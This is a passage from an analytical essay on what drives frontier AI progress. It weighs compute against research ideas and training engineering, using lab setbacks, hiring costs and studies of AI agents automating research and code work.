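where y is the score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, which stops the formula from predicting scores above 100%. The period term captures improvements that spread through the whole field, and the company term captures an advantage common to a developer's models. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

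Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the multiple of compute that would have the same effect. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first year of the data and the last nine months, so shared methods had made compute about 7.5 times as productive (10^(0.69/0.79)).

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, company differences explained 14%, and shared progress explained about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. At the frontier, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. The table compares two kinds of progress. The first is from the best model early in the period to the best one late in the period, and the second is from an early model that scored over 15% to a much smaller one that scored about the same.

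| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Increased compute alone more than accounts for the improvement in the best model. For the small models, shared methods and company advantages made up for a fiftyfold cut in compute.

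The frontier result relies on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, some 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. A commenter on MIRI's post put it at about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth of that. Using the lower figure in the same equation, compute would contribute about 1.9 of the 2.5 points. Most of GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency would also disappear, because overestimating a model's compute makes the model look inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such outside estimates and still found that compute was the largest source of frontier gains, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of how much compute contributed.

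The company term includes good datasets, teacher models and "engineering excellence" along with secret methods, so it can't separate ideas from engineering. Microsoft's models came out about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic data, which may explain part of its lead. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

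### Where the engineers' work goes in the accounts

All these studies treat compute as a given, but the amount that goes into a model depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, hardware utilization and effective training time. Engineers largely determine the last two, so much of their contribution is counted as progress from scale.

Accounts of growth record what changed, so they leave out engineering work that stopped something from getting much worse. Effective training time at Meta was lower on 98,000 GPUs than on 32,000, even with the new recovery system. By simple accounting, the extra chips produced all the growth and engineering reduced it slightly. But with the old system, and other things being equal, tripling the number of chips would have produced only about 1.4 times as much useful training, instead of 2.6 times.

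Faster code, like DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic, is often left out of measured efficiency gains too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a program that speeds up the attention calculation, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations they count. The same is true of methods for splitting a model across chips. Some changes that barely improved efficiency in their tests, such as a newer kind of normalization, make training more stable, which matters most in long training runs. Patel and Han, discussing their own result, similarly suggest that the main value of work on model design was making larger amounts of compute usable at all.

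The large share of progress credited to a few big changes is weak evidence that few people could have thought of them. Once the transformer was published in 2017, other groups stopped looking for it, so the record contains one discovery whether two groups were close to it or twenty. We can't know how long the next group would have taken to find it.

Past shares of progress also can't show what limits progress today. Compute might account for 59% of a lab's progress over the past ten years even if the lab now has idle chips and no experiment worth running on them.

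## What labs' setbacks, recoveries and hiring show

A setback can reveal more about a lab's current limits than years of growth, because the lab has to work out what was missing before it can recover. OpenAI and Meta each had a very large model that disappointed them in 2025. Both have since released much better models and explained some of what they changed.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

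OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Two former employees cited by Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* said the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. GPT-4.5 easily beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the previous year, on questions of general knowledge. But many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". GPT-4.5 also cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

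The training engineers had largely done their job, finishing a very large run despite faults such as the rare bug in a summation function. But for many purposes, their model was less useful than a cheaper one trained with a newer method.

Labs make a reasoning model by taking an ordinary pretrained model and using reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why this was initially such a cheap way to improve models. Labs had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Suppose a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that with the new techniques, the extra $4 million improved a model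 at least as much as the extra $400 million.

Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning training lets a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. The lab in the example could then spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a tenfold reduction equals about 17 months of growth (log 10/log 5 ≈ 1.43 years). The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had limited data, and the reduction varies from test to test. It is probably small for the general-knowledge questions that GPT-4.5 answered well, since practice at reasoning doesn't teach a model many new facts.

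OpenAI made both kinds of model at about the same time, so differences between companies can't explain the result. This is unusually good evidence that a new method can be worth more than a much larger training run, but weaker evidence that few people can supply such methods. Epoch AI dates the new techniques to around September 2024. By the week GPT-4.5 came out, DeepSeek had released R1 and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason before answering. A lab gains a lot by being first with an idea like this, but other labs can soon use it without hiring the inventors.

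The tenfold saving applies only to the final training run, and the method also took a great deal of compute to develop. OpenAI spent a total of about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Labs also had to design and collect good problems for the models to practise on, which takes time.

This kind of post-training becomes a worse bargain as labs do more of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs can increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would reach $200 million after eight months, and tripling it again would cost another $400 million. Reinforcement learning would then be another very large job for the training engineers. Larger models also make it harder, because every practice attempt takes more time and compute.

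This helps explain why OpenAI did not simply apply the new method to its largest model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could. Scaling further would have required practice data OpenAI didn't have, or more experiments than it had time or compute to run, and its rivals were gaining on it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says that companies didn't have enough compute to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers, or enough of it in one place for a big run. So OpenAI had engineers who could train the large model and researchers who had found the better method, but it lacked the time and compute to combine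 them.

### OpenAI's return to pretraining

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The Information, a technology news site, attributed the model's strength to improvements in pretraining and said that OpenAI had recently struggled in that area. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, more or less agreed in a podcast quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws*. He said that OpenAI had put two years into reasoning and "lost a little bit of muscle" in other areas, including pretraining and post-training. He presumably meant the parts of post-training that have little to do with reasoning. He added that OpenAI was rebuilding its abilities in those areas and had already begun to train much stronger models.

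The admission deserves some weight, because executives seldom volunteer that their company has got worse at something. But it was fairly comfortable to make, since neglect sounds better than inability and is easier to fix. If Chen's account is accurate, skill at pretraining fades without practice. A lab can still employ the people who trained its last big model and fall behind because they have spent two years on something else while the data, chips and best methods changed.

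Altman responded to Google's progress with a "code red" memo. According to Analytics India Magazine, he postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant, and encouraged teams to consider temporarily moving talented staff to priority areas. His immediate aim was to improve ChatGPT, which takes much more than pretraining. Still, the memo suggests that OpenAI was short of talented people's time as well as chips.

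Outsiders have made harsher claims about OpenAI's pretraining, but their sources are weaker. In *TPUv7*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not produced a "broadly deployed" frontier model from a successful new full-scale pretraining run since it released GPT-4o in May 2024. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever.) The words "broadly deployed" matter because OpenAI did release GPT-4.5, though at first only to customers who paid $200 a month, and it wasn't sure how long it would let developers use the model. Analytics India Magazine left out the qualification and reported that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale run for any next-generation model since GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-4.5.

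Patel and colleagues give no source for the claim, which they make in an article about the strength of the Google chips that trained Gemini 3. They take the gap as a sign of technical difficulty. But if Epoch AI's account is right, we would expect the same gap even if no run had failed, because a company that gets more from post-training has little reason to start another giant pretraining job. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a lab was unable to do such a run or chose not to.

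Reports of particular faults have slightly better sources. The Decoder cites a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat to fix bugs from pretraining. A person with knowledge of Chen's remarks told The Information that Chen had described another model to colleagues, Garlic, which was apparently doing well on OpenAI's own tests of coding and reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model*, which relays The Information's reporting, adds that Garlic included bug fixes from Shallotpeat's pretraining. All of this may come from one or two people, so the agreement between outlets is weak evidence. If the reports are true, part of the trouble was in code or data, and OpenAI could fix that part without a new idea.

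OpenAI took its next big step on April 23, 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes it as a new base model, which is what pretraining produces. In SemiAnalysis's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) call it OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since "the failed GPT-4.5", released 14 months earlier. They tried GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release. Almost all the engineers at their firm had been using Anthropic's Claude for coding, and most of them now switch between Claude and OpenAI's models.

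Kan and colleagues also say, again without giving a source, that OpenAI and Nvidia were referring only to reinforcement learning when they claimed to have trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If so, OpenAI caught up without having to pretrain on 100,000 chips at once, which is where Meta's engineers found failures most damaging.

By Chen's account, OpenAI had good ideas about reasoning but had let its pretraining slip. This supports the view that training engineering can limit even an inventive lab. But OpenAI recovered within months of his remarks, so it can't have been very short of people who could do the work once it became a priority. By then it also had newer chips and another year's progress in post-training, and GPT-5.5's test scores don't show how much each of these contributed. The recovery does count against Lockwood's view in *GPT 4.5* that the earlier model was "a nail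 in the coffin for scaling laws".

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta was further behind. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick. It also announced a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but never released it. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Behemoth used more than that and still did not clearly outperform the best models from rival labs.

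Meta therefore had plenty of compute and engineers who could keep a job on about 32,000 GPUs running with little lost time. They had trained a 2-trillion-parameter model, roughly the size Meta had announced for Behemoth. They didn't name the model, so it may not have been Behemoth. If it was, it was not good enough to release even though the machines worked well.

The parts Meta replaced are the best clues to what went wrong with Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents the new model, released in April 2026, as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul". Over nine months, Meta changed its model architecture, optimization and selection of pretraining data. It also developed a new system for reinforcement learning, which is prone to instability on large runs. The architecture and optimization changes suggest that Llama 4's design had fallen behind, and the data change suggests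 that its training data was weak. The reinforcement learning problem could have been in the method, the infrastructure or both. But a new team also tends to replace parts that worked, so the list doesn't prove that each old part was faulty.

Meta also changed its management. The new model came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Fortune (2026) reports that a separate unit works alongside it to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Many people thought Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was hedging so that work on products would continue while Wang pursued longer-term research. The reorganization shows that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied, but not whether the previous managers had chosen bad methods, failed to settle disagreements between teams, or just taken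 the blame.

Meta fitted a scaling law to small models, much as Reflection AI did for Beam, and found that the new recipe could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That gain of more than tenfold in one year is well above the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field.

But Llama 4 was a low starting point. Suppose Maverick's recipe needed four times as much compute as the best rival's. A twelvefold improvement would then put Meta three times ahead of where that rival had been a year earlier, and the rival would have improved since. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", which presumably excludes the unpublished base models behind its strongest competitors.

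Meta gives more direct evidence that its reinforcement learning became stable. As training continued, Muse Spark solved a steadily larger share of its practice tasks on the first attempt, and a larger share at least once in 16 attempts. The second result matters because training can make a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, while narrowing the range of approaches it tries. Muse Spark also improved on tasks it had not practised.

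Nobody outside Meta can work out how much compute the final model took. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta has not disclosed details including the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods. The article also reports that Muse Spark came fourth on an index of model intelligence from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model was weaker at carrying out tasks on its own. According to The Decoder, it scored 1,427 points on one test of office work, compared with 1,648 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledges gaps in coding and in long tasks of this kind.

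The company calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it tests its recipe on each generation of models before training a bigger one. A lab that does this is more likely to discover a bad recipe before paying for its largest run.

Meta in 2025 looks a lot like a lab with strong training engineers and a poor recipe. Other labs had already published many good methods, including most of the design of DeepSeek-V3, so Meta may mainly have needed better judgment about which to adopt, or a manager with the authority to act on that judgment, rather than more people who could invent a better recipe. Meta changed its recipe, data, staff and leaders within the same year, so outsiders can't tell which change helped most.

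### What employers pay for

Meta also made some very large offers to rival labs' staff in 2025. People often take offers like these as proof that a skill is rare, but a simple sum shows why a lab might pay a lot for either skill. If the lab spends C on compute each year and somebody's work saves a share s of it, then

saving = s × C

For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, a 2% gain is worth $200 million a year. A researcher could produce this gain by finding a training method that needs 2% less computation. An engineer could achieve about the same by raising effective training time from 90% to 91.8%, so the employer has no financial reason to prefer one to the other.

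The employer also shouldn't pay the full $200 million. If the next-best candidate would save 1.5%, the better one adds only 0.5%, or $50 million. And if only one in ten recruits who look this good really is, each is worth about $5 million a year more than the next-best candidate at the time of the offer. Scarcity still raises pay, because this difference is larger when a person is harder to replace.

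But the size of the compute bill matters just as much. As OpenAI's bill rose from $5 billion to $9 billion, the value of a 2% gain rose from $100 million to $180 million. People who could produce that gain became much more valuable to OpenAI, even if they were no scarcer.

Labs can also save a lot of money without either skill. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy Google's instead. On $10 billion of chips, that would be $3 billion, or 15 times the 2% gain. Labs also spend heavily on data. Kan and colleagues report that in 2025 Google budgeted at least $100 million just for difficult science and mathematics questions from outside suppliers.

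A recruit's pay also differs from her value to a lab, because pay depends on who else is bidding. Suppose an engineer is worth $200 million a year to one lab and $60 million to another, and could earn $1 million outside AI. If only the first lab is hiring, it can get her for a little over $1 million. Once the second lab starts bidding, the first has to offer more than $60 million, about sixty times as much, even though her skill is no rarer than before.

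A lab may also be paying for what a recruit knows about a rival. If Amodei is right that some secrets worth $100 million fit in a few lines of code, a person who remembers one could be worth a very large offer even if many others could do her job. Labs have legal reasons not to ask for secrets outright, but people can't forget what they have learned, including which experiments failed. Much knowledge also falls between a trade secret and ordinary skill. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic employs experts from Google on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip. These experts know how to get a lot of work out of Google's chips. Google has excellent internal tools for this that it doesn't give to customers, so few people could have learned as much elsewhere.

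High pay can also be a signal. After Llama 4, Meta had to convince good researchers and engineers that it was serious about catching up. One famous recruit may persuade ten others to join, so part of that recruit's pay is a cost of hiring the other ten. The offers may also reassure investors that the company has a plan.

Wang, Meta's most prominent hire in 2025, fits neither side of the debate very well. He came to lead the new lab, but he was known for building a data company, Scale AI, rather than for inventing methods or running large training jobs. Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in the same deal, so the price is weak evidence of what it would have paid for his work alone. Offers to less senior people are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Somebody who has run a model-building team has research taste, knowledge of infrastructure and colleagues who might follow, and the lab pays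 one price for all of it.

Advertised salaries are closer to what an ordinary member of a training team earns. Anthropic's London job pays up to £435,000 for a mix of research and engineering, but the advertisement leans towards engineering. Anthropic calls the work "highly operational" and asks for experience of training language models or deep expertise in the relevant software, chips or large distributed systems. It lists published research only as something strong candidates may also have, along with a background as a "quant", a mathematical specialist at a financial firm. Trading firms pay quants very well, so some of the salary may reflect what they could earn in finance.

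Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. This suggests that many more people could learn to do the work than have already done it, and that labs pay extra for experienced people partly to avoid waiting for others to learn. Comparing two equally senior jobs at the same lab, each requiring only one of the skills, would give better evidence of which skill is scarcer. Such jobs may be hard to find at a company whose researchers do a lot of engineering.

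## Which of the two skills AI systems are taking over

Labs now use their own AI models to write code, run experiments and propose methods. If the models make one skill plentiful, labs will be limited more by whatever the models can't do. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that people now have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before. Coding has changed roughly as the employee described. But AI systems also do well at finding new methods when a computer can quickly score the results.

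### Writing code and making it fast

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Dario Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later argued that this had not come true even at Anthropic. The 80% figure is more conservative than the company's other estimates because it covers only code merged for production use, leaving out scripts and experiments.

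The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic has a better test of skill. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

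Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. Beam's hardware utilization was 21%, so even perfect use of the chips would have made the same calculations less than five times as fast. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative than the number 52.

Anthropic also had to change how it hires performance engineers, who make programs run faster on particular chips. Since early 2024, applicants have taken a take-home test in which they speed up code for a simulated AI chip (Hume, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*). More than 1,000 people have completed it, and Anthropic hired dozens of them, including engineers who got its cluster of Amazon's Trainium chips working.

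The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that earlier models outperformed more than half of the applicants on the test, and that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within the two-hour limit. The test counts how many clock cycles the simulated chip needs, so lower scores are better. Anthropic's *original performance takehome*, a public release of the old test, lists 2,164 cycles for Opus 4 after many hours and 1,790 for Opus 4.5 in a casual session. Anthropic now uses tasks with unusual constraints, inspired by programming puzzles.

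The old test was useful because applicants who did well on it could usually learn the rest of the job. The same score from Claude is weaker evidence that Claude could set up a cluster. Anthropic also redesigned the test instead of abandoning it, so the company evidently still wants to hire more of these engineers.

### Keeping a large cluster running

In both of Anthropic's tests, the program is small and the model gets a score quickly, so it can try hundreds of changes and lose almost nothing when one fails. Engineers on a large cluster can rarely experiment this freely. Some faults appear only in very large jobs, and a ten-minute restart of Meta's 98,000 GPUs uses more than 16,000 GPU-hours. They also get no score for deciding whether to stop a run because its loss curve looks odd.

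AI systems can already do some training engineering. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

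This is much closer to real training engineering than the hiring test. Still, the fault was convenient to investigate because Claude could trigger the crash reliably and see immediately whether a change had helped. Neither was true of OpenAI's bug in a summation function. Anthropic also chose which incident to describe, and its account doesn't show how often Claude fails at such work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has broader evidence about everyday problems. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and they use agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) more to monitor runs. So routine help with infrastructure has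 become easier to get. It is much less clear that AI systems can replace the few engineers who diagnose rare faults in the largest jobs.

### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

Language models can produce plausible research ideas in any quantity, so the hard part is telling whether they are good. In an earlier study, experts rated an AI agent's ideas above those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether that advantage lasted once people carried out the ideas.

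Forty-three recruited researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea without being told its source. An AI agent had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced the other 19. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on average and could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know the source then scored the finished projects out of 10.

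| | Score as an idea | Score after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. But with only 43 projects, the difference in final scores was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. It is stronger evidence that experts judge untested ideas poorly, since the scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. That supports the view that research taste is rare among people too. The agent that generated the AI ideas used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study can't show how good AI ideas are now.

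### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents two whole research projects. Each project was the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table differs from the data a model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate GPU credits. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results.

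The agents handled the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. The humans fixed one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, but otherwise only extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents didn't lack ideas, since their initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human researchers' own first approaches. But they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after 5.

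A good researcher would have been slower to give up. A weak test, like a buggy experiment, can make a correct idea look wrong. If an idea has a 60% chance of being right and the test would miss a correct idea half the time, one failure lowers that chance only to 43%, which is usually worth a second, larger test. The agents could have afforded one, because both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

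The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the serious ones with trivial complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related finding that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. Since both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

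Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and several leaders of the project are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. This possible bias is less worrying because the rejections were not close. A repeat of the data-detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the results may well be better.

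Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgment is improving. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude to propose the next step, showing it only what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's proposal with the human's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

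The absolute figures overstate the models' ability, because the human's choice in each case was known to be poor. At 127 other moments where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since both models faced the same choices. Still, choosing the next step in a debugging session is much easier than deciding which project to spend the next six months on.

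### Ideas that a computer can score

AI systems do much better when they can find out within an hour whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on each behaviour. They read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Then they checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

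For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero, which made it hard to succeed by improving on only one test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

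For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Together they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. A researcher who had run the method even once might have noticed the damage and fixed it.

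The agents also benefited from having about 150 scored attempts, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four human ideas only about 3 points better. This can't explain all of the agents' advantage, because their methods also improved behaviour on tests they had not been trying to pass, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

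Another part of the experiment gives better evidence about the value of human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon a human idea after a fair trial, and a bad starting point does little harm when 150 trials are possible.

The agents didn't search very widely. On the problem of models agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods belonged to one family already favoured in the literature. They succeeded mostly by refining known approaches, which is more like the many small improvements labs make to a training recipe than the discovery of the transformer.

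In another test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model trained on Sonnet 5's data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 came close with very little data, though the audit covers only part of what the full training is meant to achieve.

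Anthropic reports a similar success on another safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which often happens when human researchers scale up an idea too.

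### How labs measure their own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measures of how much research their AI systems do. Anthropic rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

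Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated the work itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't check whether staff would agree that Claude "led" a given task, or whether that task mattered much to the next model. Even when Claude leads a task, a human supervisor may make the one decision that determines whether the project succeeds.

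OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though some of that time presumably went into failed attempts.

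Deciding what to work on still accounted for a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This fits the view that people still make those decisions, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes them, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence even if the project's code may take thousands of lines.

### Why research has not doubled in speed

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

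Anthropic's staff had given much higher estimates of their own output. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises this problem in discussing Anthropic's February risk report. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

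Large gains in coding are compatible with a modest gain overall. If AI speeds up one part of a project, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the part took and s is how many times faster it becomes. This is known as Amdahl's law. If coding took half the time and becomes eight times as fast, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project could be only twice as fast.

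The rest of the time goes into many things besides judgment, including waiting for experiments to finish. Two of the new bottlenecks at Anthropic are engineering problems. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so the company now also uses Claude to look for defects. After the number of merges per day grew more than tenfold, the system for managing code changes became Anthropic's biggest development bottleneck, and its engineers took five months to replace it. So faster coding can raise the demand for other kinds of engineering, at least for a while.

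Anthropic also reports a rapid increase in new ideas, tools and projects, far more than it can pursue. This is evidence against a general shortage of ideas inside the company. The surplus makes choosing what to pursue more important, because every weak project uses people and chips that a better one could have used.

### Which work is easier to staff

A lab now needs fewer people to write ordinary research code, speed up small programs, run experiments that someone else has specified, help colleagues whose jobs keep crashing, or search for improvements that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for the model behind each agent and $150 an hour for each human researcher.

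Ideas that can be tested quickly and automatically therefore seem to be getting easier to obtain about as fast as engineering that can be tested the same way. The evidence about ideas is weaker, because the experiments on them mostly used one generation of models and gave people far fewer chances to improve their work, whereas Anthropic has given the same coding task to successive models for a year.

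Many ideas at frontier labs have such a test. A new optimizer or learning-rate schedule can be scored by the loss of a small model, just as faster code can be scored by its running time. Agents should be able to take over much of the search for such ideas, even though it is research. Finding a fault that appears only on 100,000 GPUs is engineering, but most trials take a lot of compute. A ten-minute restart at Meta's scale would use as much GPU time as about 33,000 of the half-hour trials in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

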